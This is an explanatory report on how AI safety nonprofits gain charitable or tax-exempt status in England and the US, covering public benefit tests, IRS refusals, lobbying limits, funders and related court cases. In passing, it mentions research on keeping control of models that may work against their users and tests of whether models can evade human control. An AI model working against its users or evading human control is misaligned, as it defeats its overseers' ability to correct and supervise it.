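# Public benefit and philanthropic funding in AI safety

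## What public benefit means in law and in grantmaking

AI safety is research, policy work and public education meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including loss of human control over them. Companies that build AI do some of this work, but nonprofit organisations that depend on donations do a good deal of it. A charity regulator or tax authority decides whether such an organisation has charitable status, and a funder decides whether its work is worth paying for. Both refer to public benefit but mean rather different things by it.

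The London Initiative for Safe AI, a research centre in Hackney, faced both decisions within a few months. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, registered it on 14 January 2025, according to the Commission's *Governance SAFE AI LONDON LTD* page. The Commission had to consider the centre's objects, the clause in a charity's governing document that states its purposes. The Commission's *SAFE AI LONDON LTD* entry lists two: to advance education in AI safety, through research and public debate, and to protect public safety and health by contributing to the safe development and regulation of AI. In March, Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, recommended a grant of £1,268,000 for the centre's general support, according to its *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025). It had to consider whether the money would do more good there than elsewhere.

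A regulator seldom makes that second comparison. The Charity Commission's *An evolving charity sector* (2025) reports that the regulator processed 9,840 applications in the financial year 2024-25 and approved just 53% of new ones. The applicants were not competing for places, so any number of them could have passed. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, does make the comparison. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety grantmaking expects to keep refusing many proposals, "even good ones", to save money for the most important bets, which is not a reason the Commission could use to turn down a qualifying charity.

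### The test in England and Wales

Under the Charities Act 2011, a charity must exist for charitable purposes only and come under the control of the High Court. A charitable purpose must be for the public benefit and fall within one of thirteen descriptions in the Act. Twelve of these are specific, such as the advancement of education, and the last covers purposes analogous to those already recognised.

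A charitable purpose must be of a recognised kind and must benefit the public, and a purpose can meet one condition but fail the other. The Charity Commission's *Public benefit* (2013), an analysis of the case law, gives an example of each failure. Providing housing to people who are not in charitable need may well be good for the community, but the courts held that it is not a recognised charitable purpose. A school for pickpockets might count as education, but it would fail because it does not benefit the public.

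The Charity Commission's guidance for trustees, *Public benefit* (2013), divides public benefit into two parts. The "benefit aspect" requires a purpose to be beneficial in a way that can be identified and, where necessary, proved by evidence rather than personal views. Nobody has to prove that emergency aid after an earthquake is useful, but the Commission may ask for evidence of the educational merit of training programmes, which many AI safety groups offer. The benefit need not be measurable. The Commission accepts, for example, that looking at paintings can benefit people by developing their taste.

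Any harm that results from the purpose must not outweigh the benefit. The Commission also relies on evidence here, and where the benefit is obvious and commonly recognised, it requires clear and substantial evidence of harm before it will reject a purpose.

To meet the "public aspect", a purpose must benefit the public in general or a sufficient section of it, which has no fixed minimum size. In the Charity Commission's view, conserving an endangered species benefits the public in general, and preventing AI disasters would seem to do so as well. The Commission's *What, who, how, where SAFE AI LONDON LTD* page includes "The General Public/mankind" among those the London centre helps. Private benefit (gain to particular people or companies) must be incidental, meaning that it is a necessary result or by-product of carrying out the purpose. For example, a researcher who leaves a charity's training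 course with better job prospects has gained privately, but it is hard to train people without improving their prospects.

Three further rules from the Charity Commission's analysis are relevant to work of uncertain value. A donor's belief that a purpose does good is not evidence that it does. A court will not recognise a purpose as charitable if it thinks the benefit cannot be proved or disproved. A purpose is political, and therefore not charitable, if a principal aim is to change the law or reverse government policy. This is partly because judges have no way to decide whether the change would be an improvement.

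Under these rules, the wording of an organisation's objects matters a great deal. An organisation whose stated purpose is to prevent human extinction by AI might have to provide evidence of the danger and of its own ability to reduce it. One that advances education in AI safety has to show that its research and teaching have educational value, which they may have even if the feared disaster was never going to happen. The London centre's second object, on public safety, could not rely on educational value. It had to pass on its own, since the Commission assesses each purpose separately and does not let the benefit of one make up for a lack of it in another.

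### The test in the United States

American charitable status is largely a matter of tax law. The IRS, the federal tax agency, describes the bodies exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code as those "organized and operated exclusively for exempt purposes". A Treasury regulation, the IRS's *Organizations organized and operated for religious, charitable, scientific, testing for public safety* (2019), sets out two tests. The organisational test requires an applicant's articles to limit it to exempt purposes and to dedicate its assets to such purposes if it closes. The operational test covers conduct and is looser than "exclusively" suggests, since an organisation passes if it engages primarily in activities that further an exempt purpose and no more than an insubstantial part of its work does anything else.

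The exempt purposes include charitable, scientific and educational ones, as well as testing for public safety. Scientific research has a separate rule. Gifts to organisations exempt only for public safety testing do not qualify for the usual tax deduction. A group that tests AI models and relies on donations therefore has good reason to present its work as scientific or educational, even though public safety testing might seem the more natural category.

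An educational organisation may argue for a point of view, provided it sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for people to reach their own conclusions. It may not take part in election campaigns at all, and lobbying for legislation must not be a substantial part of its work. A group that campaigned only for a statutory pause in AI development would have trouble qualifying, because it could achieve its main objective only through new legislation. It might instead be exempt as a social welfare organisation under section 501(c)(4).

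The organisation must also serve a public rather than a private interest. In one example in the regulation, a nonprofit teaches a programme that its president developed, and the president's company owns the rights, sets the tuition fees and collects royalties. The nonprofit fails this test even if the royalties are reasonable, because its only activity is run for the benefit of the president and the company. The IRS's *Exempt Organizations Technical Guide TG 3-8* (2025) distinguishes this from inurement, a narrower violation in which insiders take a share of the organisation's net earnings. Any inurement disqualifies an organisation from exemption, but some private benefit to outsiders is allowed if it is incidental.

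A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose alongside the interests of its shareholders. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is one. Unlike a charity, such a company may pay dividends, and its owners may sell their shares at a profit. It does not have to pass the tests above, and a gift to it earns no charitable deduction. Funders aren't bound by those tests, and some invest in for-profit companies when they think the work is useful.

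### What taxpayers have at stake

Through the tax system, charities receive some of their funding from people who never chose to give. A 501(c)(3) organisation is exempt from federal income tax, and its donors can generally deduct their gifts. If a donor taxed at 30% gives $1,000 to an AI safety charity and deducts it, the donor's tax bill falls by $300, so the gift costs the donor $700. The Treasury forgoes the other $300, which other taxpayers bear through higher taxes or reduced services, whether or not they share the donor's fears about AI. In return, they get some assurance that the charity's assets will stay with public purposes, even after it closes.

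English judges have disagreed about whether charities' tax relief should affect the legal test for charitable status. In *Dingle v Turner*, a 1972 House of Lords case, Lord Cross thought tax privileges were relevant to whether a purpose should count as charitable. One of the other judges agreed with him and three had doubts. The Charity Commission treats tax relief as a matter for Parliament and the revenue authorities, and judges new purposes by comparing them with earlier decisions. Registration therefore doesn't mean the Commission has found that a charity gives taxpayers good value.

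### What AI safety organisations do

Some kinds of AI safety organisation fit these rules better than others. Technical research groups try to make AI systems easier to understand and control. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) names three aims for this work: systems should be legible, so that people can understand how they represent concepts internally; steerable, so that simple interventions change their behaviour predictably; and cooperative, so that many AIs and humans together produce good outcomes. Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, is known for studying how to keep control of a model that may be working against its users.

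Other groups evaluate finished models for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour, or gather public data on where the technology is heading, as Epoch AI does. Training organisations run courses and fellowships. MATS, for instance, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers as mentors. Policy groups work on audits, export controls and proposed regulation, and advocacy groups try to win public support, sometimes for halting the most advanced development. Research and training fit easily under education or science. The limits on political purposes and lobbying begin to matter with advocacy, though a particular donor may think it the most valuable work.

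The benefit is hard to show for all of them. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, point out that an extinction would be unique and irreversible, so there are few past cases to learn from. If no catastrophe happens, it is still hard to tell whether a particular project helped prevent one, or whether the danger ever existed. Environmental funders can measure water quality or carbon emissions, but AI safety funders rely on indirect signs, and which signs they trust depends on what they already believe about how a catastrophe would happen.

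An AI safety project may even do harm. Lightcone Infrastructure, which supports the field, closed one of its core programmes out of serious concern that it might have done harm by helping to speed up AI progress. This seems a deeper problem than lack of measurement, because a funder who mistakes a harmful project for a beneficial one does more damage by giving more.

### How funders compare uses of money

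Many funders handle the uncertainty by estimating a grant's expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. They also consider its counterfactual impact, the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. Campos and Schiff illustrate counterfactual impact with a researcher, Alice. If ten other teams are pursuing the same research, they might have found the same results without her, and a grant to her achieves much less than her published output suggests. Without the grant, Alice might also have done something else of value, or the money might have gone to someone else.

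An invented example puts the two together. Suppose a $1 million research project would lower the chance of human extinction by one in ten million. About 8 billion people are alive, so the expected benefit is

8,000,000,000 × 0.0000001 = 800 lives.

Suppose there is a 75% chance that another funder would have paid for the same project. This grant then makes the difference in only the remaining 25% of cases, so the figure falls to 200 lives, ignoring whatever the other funder does with the money it saves. A health programme that could save 250 lives for the same $1 million would be the better choice.

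But extinction would also prevent every later generation from being born. If a donor counts one future generation of 8 billion people, and gives them the same weight as people now alive, the research figure doubles to 400 and the ranking reverses. Whether to count them is a value judgement that evidence about AI cannot settle. The figure is also uncertain because nobody can measure a probability as small as one in ten million. If the true probability were ten times smaller, the 400 would fall to 40. Some funders accept such odds across a whole portfolio and expect most of their grants to fail, a policy known as hits-based giving. Others distrust any calculation that depends so heavily on a guess.

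Charity law does not require this kind of calculation. The Charity Commission considers people "now and in the future" when it decides whether a class of beneficiaries is too small, but its guidance does not cover how to weigh people not yet born against people alive today. A charity can therefore satisfy the regulator and still seem a poor use of money to a donor, because of an estimate or moral view that the regulator did not have to consider.

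### Who pays for the work

A few large funders dominate. Manifund, a platform through which donors pay for projects, keeps a running list, and the November edition of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) has these as the six largest by expected giving in 2026:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
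| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |

The thirteen funders on the list total about $1.85 billion for 2026, up from roughly $570 million in 2025. These figures are best guesses, and they count some money twice where one funder gives through another. Totals also depend on what is included. Coefficient Giving, for example, puts its own 2025 commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $351 million, up from $168 million in 2024. Funding is growing very fast on either count, and one funder supplies more than half of the money expected this year.

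Much of the money comes from a small number of technology fortunes. TNW reports that Coefficient Giving has directed about $7 billion to all its causes since 2014. Most of its funding comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was the only backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund until Moskovitz joined him for its main 2026 round. Longview mostly advises wealthy donors, and Astralis pools gifts from more than a dozen.

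The OpenAI Foundation is different because its wealth is a large stake in a company that builds AI. More charitable money may come from shares in AI companies. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

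## How AI safety groups gained charitable status in England and the United States

The London Initiative for Safe AI was not the first group of its kind on the English register. The Charity Commission had registered the Atlas Computing Initiative a year earlier, according to the Charity Commission's *Atlas Computing Initiative CIO* page, and the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2021. The Charity Commission's *Center on Long-Term Risk* entry describes a body that researches emerging technologies, particularly AI, and makes grants to others who do the same. It had 17 employees and an income of £2.31 million in 2024, nearly all of it from donations. The objects of the three charities overlap a good deal:

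| Charity | Registered | Education | Public safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center on Long-Term Risk | July 2021 | Education, mainly in emerging technologies such as AI, through research, grants, events and coaching | No specific object, but a clause allows any other charitable purpose |
| Atlas Computing Initiative | January 2024 | Education of the public in AI and its safe use | Research into the safe development, use and control of AI, and free software tools |
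| London Initiative for Safe AI | January 2025 | Education in AI safety, through research and public debate | Contributing to the safe development, use, governance and regulation of AI |

All three charities list education first among their objects and promise to share the "useful results" of their research. Atlas makes that promise under its public safety object, and the other two make it under education. The similar wording suggests that their lawyers had a good idea of what the Charity Commission accepts. The London centre seems to have changed its objects or other rules late in the process, since Companies House registered a change to its articles on 10 January 2025, four days before the Commission registered the charity.

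None of the charitable objects mentions extinction, catastrophe or loss of control. The omission is most noticeable for the Center on Long-Term Risk, whose researchers are known for studying how advanced AI might cause suffering on an enormous scale. Its objects refer only to the "potential benefits and risks" of new technologies.

### What an education object avoids and requires

A charity that relies on education as its charitable purpose does not have to prove that a disaster is likely. If the Center on Long-Term Risk published a study of how AI systems negotiating for rival countries might end up threatening each other, the Commission could ask whether the study is competent and whether people can learn from it. It would not have to decide whether such negotiations will ever take place or how many lives the study might save, though a donor choosing between the centre and a malaria charity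 would want to know both.

A public safety object is more demanding, because the charity has to show that its work helps to protect people. The charity can cite harms that AI systems already cause, such as insecure software and bad medical advice, rather than the risk of human extinction. Evidence of these existing harms is much easier to collect. The register lists each charity's objects but not the Commission's reasons for accepting them, so outsiders cannot tell which dangers Atlas and the London centre relied on.

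In return, the charities have to publish their findings. This could be awkward for AI safety researchers, who sometimes find a way to make a model do something dangerous and would rather not publish the method. The word "useful" leaves some room for judgement, and a charity could reasonably publish the general finding without the instructions. A charity that gave most of its findings to a single AI company would have more trouble showing how it educated the public.

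Education also needs some balance to count as charitable. English courts do not accept political propaganda as education, even when it is sincere. The Center on Long-Term Risk undertakes to improve understanding of benefits as well as risks, and the London centre undertakes to contribute to public debate "in a broad and diverse way". A charity may still conclude that AI is very dangerous, provided it gives people the means to judge that conclusion for themselves.

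The London centre's reference to regulation comes closest to a political purpose, but it could mean giving technical advice to officials already drafting rules, which need not be political. The Commission would probably have refused an object of securing a ban on the most advanced models, because that would have required a change in the law.

### A refusal despite approved wording

Good drafting does not guarantee registration. The First-tier Tribunal's decision in *Fundamental Freedom Limited v Charity Commission for England and Wales* (2024) concerned a group that opposed the government's COVID policies. The group used the Commission's own sample wording to state its object, which was to promote human rights. The tribunal had earlier accepted the same wording, apart from a phrase about educating the public, from the Human Dignity Trust. The Commission had still refused Fundamental Freedom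 five times, for various reasons.

Fundamental Freedom argued that its objects were clear, so the tribunal had no reason to look at anything else. The Commission replied that an applicant could then escape scrutiny by copying the model wording. The tribunal decided that it could consider other evidence when public benefit was in doubt, especially since the applicant had to prove its case. It read the group's website, strategic plan and litigation policy, and heard evidence from the group's chief executive, Hannah Rose.

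In her evidence, Rose spoke at length about a "COVID hoax" theory, which the group intended to raise before the International Criminal Court. She confirmed that American benefactors wanted to donate shares through a charity, partly for tax reasons. When asked what else the group might work on, she could not give an example. The tribunal concluded that the group's real purpose was to challenge government policy through litigation, and that it wanted charitable status mainly to obtain American money.

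The tribunal also doubted that the work would do more good than harm. Some people would gain support and a chance to litigate, but the group could also encourage mistrust of public health agencies. The tribunal said it could not weigh these effects against each other, and that a purpose cannot be charitable if its public benefit cannot be proved.

In *When model charitable objects are not charitable*, the law firm Birketts finds parts of the decision hard to follow and questions how the tribunal could call the objects too broad when the Commission had written them. It prefers to read the case as one about political purposes. The Human Dignity Trust also litigated, but it tested whether particular laws were valid given states' existing human rights obligations, whereas Fundamental Freedom's political activity was an end in itself. The decision does not bind later tribunals, but Birketts still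 advises charities to be careful with model wording.

An AI safety group could face similar difficulties if it copied the London centre's objects but its website and strategy dealt only with a campaign to make Parliament halt AI development. The Commission could reasonably treat the campaign as the group's real purpose. If the group instead mainly did research and occasionally argued for a law that its findings supported, the political work would probably count as incidental. American money would not be a problem in itself. For example, Open Philanthropy, an American funder, gave the London centre a grant that supported the work described in the centre's objects.

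The First-tier Tribunal also remarked that human rights, unlike education, have no definition as a charitable purpose and are much more contested, which may be another reason for AI safety groups to rely on education. The remark about proof seems more worrying for any group whose only stated purpose is to prevent a catastrophe, since nobody can yet show that a particular project makes one less likely.

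### The American rule on scientific research

An American group can also rely on education, but a technical laboratory is more likely to describe its work as scientific. The Treasury regulation on 501(c)(3) organisations includes a rule on research "in the public interest". Nonprofit Law Blog's *Starting a Nonprofit* divides this rule into three questions: whether the activity is scientific, whether it is research, and whether it is in the public interest.

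The regulation defines neither "scientific" nor "research". Its main guidance is to exclude work that companies routinely do as part of their business, such as the ordinary testing or inspection of products and the design or construction of equipment. Using scientific methods is therefore not enough to qualify, because most technology companies use them too.

Work that falls outside the exclusion must still be in the public interest. An organisation can show this in three ways, set out in Ezel's *Open-source software group denied charitable exemption* (2024), a tax research service's transcript of an IRS letter. The organisation can make its results available to the public without discrimination, do the research for a federal, state or local government body, or direct the research toward benefiting the public.

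A laboratory that studies how language models represent concepts internally and publishes everything it finds would probably qualify for charitable status without much trouble. A group that studies how models might help someone make a biological weapon may not want to publish its full results. It could instead work for a government agency, or argue that its research is directed toward benefiting the public even though some details stay secret.

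Publishing results satisfies only the public interest requirement. It does not turn ordinary product development into scientific research.

Under the IRS regulation, the separate category of testing for public safety includes safety tests of consumer products such as electrical goods. An old ruling on drug testing suggests that AI evaluation may not fit this category when the manufacturer is the customer.

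### Testing a company's model for a fee

A hypothetical nonprofit has a budget of $5 million, $4 million of it from an AI company. In return, the nonprofit tests the company's new models before release to check whether they can help build weapons or evade human control. The company decides which models to submit and uses the results to reassure its customers and regulators. The nonprofit is free to publish what it finds.

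The facts are close to those in the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 68-373* (1968). A nonprofit tested drugs for pharmaceutical companies, which needed the results before the Food and Drug Administration would let them sell the drugs. The companies chose the drugs and supplied all of the nonprofit's income. Scientific and medical journals were free to publish the results.

The IRS refused the exemption. It held that clinical testing is an ordinary part of a drug company's business, even when it requires highly qualified staff. The work also did not count as testing for public safety, because a drug is not a consumer product until the authorities approve it for sale. The testing mainly served the manufacturer's private interest.

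On this reasoning, the AI evaluator would probably fail too. Its tests are part of preparing a product for release, and they save the company from doing the work itself or buying it elsewhere. An unreleased model looks like an unapproved drug in this respect. The evaluator's expertise would not help its case, just as the freedom to publish did not help the drug tester's.

There are arguments on the other side. Clinical trials follow established methods, whereas evaluators are still working out how to measure whether a model is dangerous, so an evaluation may involve some research. The people at risk from a weapon are also mostly not the company's customers. But the first argument gets weaker as the methods become established and AI companies treat such tests as routine. The 1968 ruling is about drugs, and it is uncertain how far the IRS would extend it to AI.

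The answer could well change if the nonprofit organised its work differently. Suppose donors supply $4.8 million of the $5 million, and the staff choose which models to study, develop new tests and publish them for anyone to use. Paid evaluations bring in the other $200,000, or 4% of the budget. The main activity would then look like research in the public interest. The paid work might count as an insubstantial part, but the nonprofit could not be certain because the regulation sets no percentage.

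The group might also decide on its own initiative to test chatbots already on sale. This is much closer to testing electrical goods, though the group would still want to qualify as scientific or educational so that donors could deduct their gifts.

### Three refusals

The IRS has applied these rules to refuse charitable status to two open-source software bodies and an organiser of AI competitions, in letters released in 2023 and 2024. The published versions leave out names and other identifying details.

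The first letter, from the IRS (2023), concerned a nonprofit that developed an open-source platform. References to "smart contracts" suggest that the platform was a blockchain network. The nonprofit said it spent most of its effort on research and maintaining public infrastructure, and that all its results would be free to the public. It also made grants for applications, including a marketplace for services and a program to protect users from scams.

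The IRS compared this to a commercial software company developing new products. It called the work "science for the sake of business", a phrase from a 1950 court case about oil refining, because the work stood to benefit a whole industry. Free source code did not change this conclusion. Ezel's *Exemption denied for commercial software development and private benefit* (2023), a transcript of the full letter, contains several further reasons. Education and grants made up about 20% of the applicant's activity, too little to outweigh the rest. Its main donor, which the IRS treated as a private interest, had stated in writing that it expected economic benefits equal to the value of its gift. The applicant's grant agreements also gave it no control over how the money was used.

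An IRS letter released in February 2024 concerned an association of volunteers who developed an open-source operating system. The association paid for infrastructure, tested changes to the software and helped new programmers learn. A for-profit company owned the copyrights. The IRS again considered the work ordinary software development, and decided that the association served the company and the board members whose work it financed. It also rejected the argument that free software is a public work like a park or a lake, reasoning that software is not a physical facility and that governments do not ordinarily provide it at public expense.

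The competition organiser came closest to AI research. According to Ezel's *AI competition organization denied charitable exemption* (2024), it ran contests in which teams submitted AI agents that played each other. Anyone with basic programming skills could enter for free. The organiser published the code for the game environment and some tutorials, and claimed that the contests educated people about AI. A for-profit company hosted the contests, and its parent company provided most of the prize money. One of the organiser's board members worked for the host.

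The sponsors received publicity and access to possible recruits, and often contacted the best competitors about jobs. The IRS decided that the contests served the private interests of sponsors and participants. It gave little weight to the educational claim because the organiser offered no explicit training. It also rejected the scientific claim, partly because the teams owned their code and any resulting research. This seems a little harsh, since the teams could choose an open-source licence and typically did. But the organiser did not require them to publish, and the sponsors' benefits would have been a problem anyway.

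In all three letters, the IRS also held that the general public is not a charitable class, because it includes people who are neither poor nor distressed. In England, however, a charitable purpose may benefit the public in general. Atlas's objects include developing free software tools, the sort of activity that the IRS refused to treat as charitable. An American version of Atlas would be wise to make research its main activity and treat any software as a way of sharing the results.

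These letters are not strong authority, however, partly because the law bars citing them as precedent. None of the applicants protested within the 30 days allowed, so the proposed refusals became final and the reasoning never reached a court.

Some lawyers think the IRS has gone too far in refusing tax exemption to open-source organisations. Gniady's *IRS Continues to Close Open-Source Software Out of Tax-Exempt Universe* complains that the refusals have continued since about 2012 without proper guidance. The IRS approved several open-source organisations in the 1990s, and the Mozilla Foundation, known for the Firefox browser, obtained 501(c)(3) status in 2003. Gniady argues that open licences can keep any private benefit incidental. Bloomberg Tax's *Open-Source Coders Who Benefit the Public Should Be Tax-Exempt* makes a similar case and adds that the IRS itself relies on open-source code.

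The IRS refused another open-source organisation in a letter released in February 2026, according to Missouri Southern State University's *Tax-Exempt Status Denied for Software Organization* (2026). It also refused a group that combined empirical research on internet censorship with free software for getting around it. AI safety groups that spend much of their time building tools may therefore need more than a research programme alongside the software to qualify for charitable status.

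### AI safety groups that are exempt

Even so, AI safety groups do obtain the exemption. The Center for AI Safety (2025) describes itself in its terms of use as a 501(c)(3) nonprofit that reduces "societal-scale risks from artificial intelligence". It publishes research and teaching materials, which fit the scientific and educational categories fairly well. Its work is meant to benefit everyone, as the software bodies said theirs was, but a scientific or educational organisation does not have to serve the poor or distressed in particular.

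Links with AI companies do not necessarily prevent a group from gaining charitable status either. Large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI, which develops guidance on responsible AI, and its 2017 board included Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society* shows that gifts to the partnership are tax-deductible. In 2024 it had revenue of $9.02 million, of which 93% came from contributions and none from fees for its programmes. In 2022, such fees brought in $350,000, about 5% of revenue. The drug tester, by contrast, was funded entirely by payments from the companies it served.

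METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is closer to the invented evaluator. It tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, and ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* page lists it in a database of organisations that claim tax exemption. OpenAI also began as a tax-exempt research organisation.

There is no known published ruling in which the IRS refused charitable status to an organisation because it worked on AI safety. A few refusals involve AI in some way. Ezel's *Software licensing organization denied section 501(c)(3) status* (2019), for instance, describes an applicant whose software helped communities hold structured discussions and used AI to group similar comments. The IRS objected to the applicant's commercial licences and to the free training it gave private service providers, and AI had little to do with the decision.

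This supports only limited conclusions. An applicant can withdraw before the IRS decides, and a published refusal can be hard to recognise once identifying details are removed. More importantly, the IRS does not publish its reasons for approving an application, so it is unclear whether it accepted that advanced AI is dangerous or simply saw familiar kinds of research and teaching.

Some approvals may involve little scrutiny. The operating system group applied on Form 1023-EZ, a short form on which small organisations briefly describe their mission and attest that they meet the requirements. The IRS asked that group for more information, but a group whose description raised no questions might never have to explain its theory of AI risk.

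The English register has a similar gap because it lists only charities that the Commission accepted. An AI safety group that was refused might go unnoticed unless it appealed.

### Lobbying limits and 501(c)(4) arms

Exemption limits political work, which matters to any group that wants new laws on AI. Under the IRS regulation, an organisation lobbies if it contacts legislators to support or oppose legislation, urges the public to do so, or advocates passing or rejecting a law. Legislation includes action by Congress, state legislatures and local councils, as well as referendums. The definition does not mention rules made by government agencies, so a group puts its exemption at less risk by commenting on a draft technical standard than by asking senators to vote for a bill.

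A group whose main objective depends on new legislation can still stay within the rules if it publishes nonpartisan analysis instead of campaigning. A group that compared several proposals for licensing AI developers, and published the arguments for and against each, would be in a much better position than one that existed to get a particular licensing bill passed.

The rule that lobbying must not be a "substantial" part of a charity's work is vague, so many charities can choose a test based on spending instead, known as the 501(h) election. Section 4911 of the tax code sets the ceiling. A charity may spend on lobbying up to 20% of the first $500,000 of its spending on exempt purposes, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest. For a charity that spends $2 million, this comes to

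$100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $25,000 = $250,000.

A charity may spend no more than a quarter of this, or $62,500, on urging the public to contact legislators. The overall ceiling stops rising at $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million. As AI safety groups grow beyond that size, they can therefore spend a smaller share of their budgets on lobbying. A charity with a budget of $50 million could spend only 2%.

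The limit on lobbying by charities is the main reason to add a 501(c)(4) arm, a separate social welfare organisation that may make lobbying its principal activity. The charity keeps the research and public education, and the 501(c)(4) campaigns for bills. The Center for AI Safety's arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced AI models that the governor vetoed in 2024. The two organisations need separate accounts because the charity cannot use tax-deductible gifts to pay for lobbying that it could not do itself.

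A 501(c)(4) organisation is also exempt from income tax, but its donors generally cannot deduct their gifts. A donor taxed at 30% can give $1,000 to an AI safety charity at a cost of $700, but the same gift to the charity's lobbying arm would cost the full $1,000.

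## Court rulings on research and causes whose benefit is in doubt

The AI safety charities on the English register all put education first among their objects. Some of the most useful rulings on what counts as education in charity law, and on when campaigning disqualifies an organisation, come from cases about reviving the dead, the occult, gay rights and the traditional family. Two of these rulings are from New Zealand, whose charity law grew out of England's. Judges there cite English cases freely, but English courts do not have to follow New Zealand rulings.

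### Research that may never succeed

Cryonics is the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures after death, in the hope that later medicine can revive them. The Foundation for Reversal of Solid State Hypothermia and the Foundation for Anti-Aging Research, two New Zealand foundations that planned to fund cryonics research, applied to register as charities in late 2011. The Charities Registration Board refused both applications in July 2013.

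The Board accepted that the foundations would share whatever they learned. But research must also be useful to count as education, and the Board thought this research was not, according to Cryonics Legal's *New Zealand High Court rules that funding of cryonics research is charitable*. The Board reasoned that cryonics was not an "accepted academic discipline", that the foundations had not shown that education in New Zealand might cover it, and that mainstream scientists did not agree it was feasible. Rainey Collins' *Cryopreservation*, a law firm's note on the refusal, adds that the Board thought the subject lacked academic credibility.

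The foundations appealed, and in September 2016 Justice Ellis of the High Court ordered their registration. She held that the Board had set the standard for usefulness far too high. In reasoning quoted by Parry Field, another New Zealand law firm, she described usefulness as a minimal standard that excludes only research "demonstrably devoid of merit", such as an attempt to prove that the earth is flat. She thought that objective evidence could easily establish that research had no merit, and that a dispute among scientists fell well short of establishing this.

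The judge also considered research whose goal may be out of reach. She pointed to the Mars Society New Zealand Charitable Trust, a registered charity that encourages research leading to the settlement of Mars. Work toward such a goal is likely to produce useful knowledge "along the way, regardless of whether the endpoint is ever achieved". The evidence before her was that cryonics research would probably help with organ transplants, in vitro fertilisation, stem cell research and the treatment of various diseases. It could therefore advance education even if no frozen patient is ever revived. The regulator, Charities Services, accepts in its account of the ruling, *The Foundation for Anti-Aging Research v Charities Registration Board*, that research is useful in the charitable sense if it is likely to add to human knowledge.

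The foundations were less successful in arguing that they would also relieve the "aged and impotent", an old charitable purpose that covers elderly and disabled people. Cryonics Legal explains that the judge thought this purpose concerned the needs of people who are still alive. Research might eventually lead to medical discoveries that helped them, but such relief seemed too indirect and contingent. Under education, by contrast, the benefit is the knowledge itself, which researchers could produce whether or not revival ever became possible.

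Justice Ellis also objected to how officials had collected evidence. The chief executive of the Department of Internal Affairs, who advises the Board, had consulted a cryonics organisation's website and a 2001 book about what happens to dead bodies. The judge thought the Board should have given the internet material no weight, and doubted whether officials could consider anything beyond what an applicant supplied. This seems too restrictive. An organisation that wants to fund research is seldom the most reliable source on whether the research has merit, and a regulator who could use only that organisation's account would hardly ever find clear evidence of nonsense.

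Both foundations have since closed. One closed in 2020, according to Charities Services' *The Foundation for Reversal of Solid State Hypothermia*, and the other in June 2024. The annual returns in Charities Services' *Foundation for Anti-Aging Research* show total spending of about NZ$9.4 million, more than half of it in the last 15 months. The register does not show what the research found, and the foundation's charitable status never depended on the research succeeding.

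In England, Cryonics UK won an appeal to keep its charitable status, according to *Cryonics UK Wins Appeal to Retain Charitable Status*, an account on Cryonics Legal, a site sympathetic to cryonics. The Charity Commission suggested that the group's broad objects, on organ preservation and anti-ageing research, disguised its real purpose. But the Commission had destroyed its old records and could only guess at why it had registered the group. The missing records seem to have influenced the outcome more than the merits of the research did.

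### A subject without clear boundaries

The Research Network for the Study of Esoteric Practice (RENSEP) supports the academic study of esotericism, a loose family of beliefs and practices that includes alchemy, astrology and spiritualism. It applied to the Charity Commission in May 2024. The Commission refused the application, confirmed its refusal on review, and won the appeal in the First-tier Tribunal, *Andrea Centore & Anor v The Charity Commission for England and Wales* (2026).

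The tribunal considered the application afresh instead of checking whether the Commission had acted reasonably. The two trustees who appealed had to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that RENSEP's purposes were exclusively charitable and for the public benefit. If doubt remained, the tribunal had to refuse. In the cryonics foundations' case, New Zealand's High Court had presumed that educational research benefits the public and asked whether anything rebutted the presumption. The English Charities Act allows no such presumption, so uncertainty that had not harmed the foundations' case could defeat RENSEP's.

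RENSEP's main object was to educate the public, "particularly amongst academics", about esotericism. It would fund research, publish accessible material, organise conferences and digitise records. When the Commission asked what esotericism meant, RENSEP's lawyers admitted that a concise definition was "tricky". They supplied a definition that referred to hidden realities, higher forms of knowledge and the efficacy of ritual, and ended with eight examples introduced by "includes (but is not limited to)".

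This wording worried the tribunal because RENSEP could later add beliefs and practices that nobody had assessed. Once RENSEP was on the register, the law would presume it to be charitable. A barrister who advised RENSEP had pointed out that other fields of study have "doubt around the edges". The tribunal thought esotericism was less clearly defined than any of his examples, and the lack of a boundary was enough for the application to fail.

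The tribunal also found that RENSEP had not shown that esotericism, so loosely defined, was worthy of study, or that its teaching would be balanced. On both points, it mostly adopted the Commission's arguments without repeating them. The evidence also suggested a private benefit to people who practise rituals, and helping someone perform a ritual would not count as education in the way that studying why people perform it would. Finally, the tribunal found a "fatal contradiction" between RENSEP's website and its expert opinions, one of which gave the rise of conspiracy theories as a reason to study the subject. The decision does not quote the website, so it is hard to tell how serious the contradiction was.

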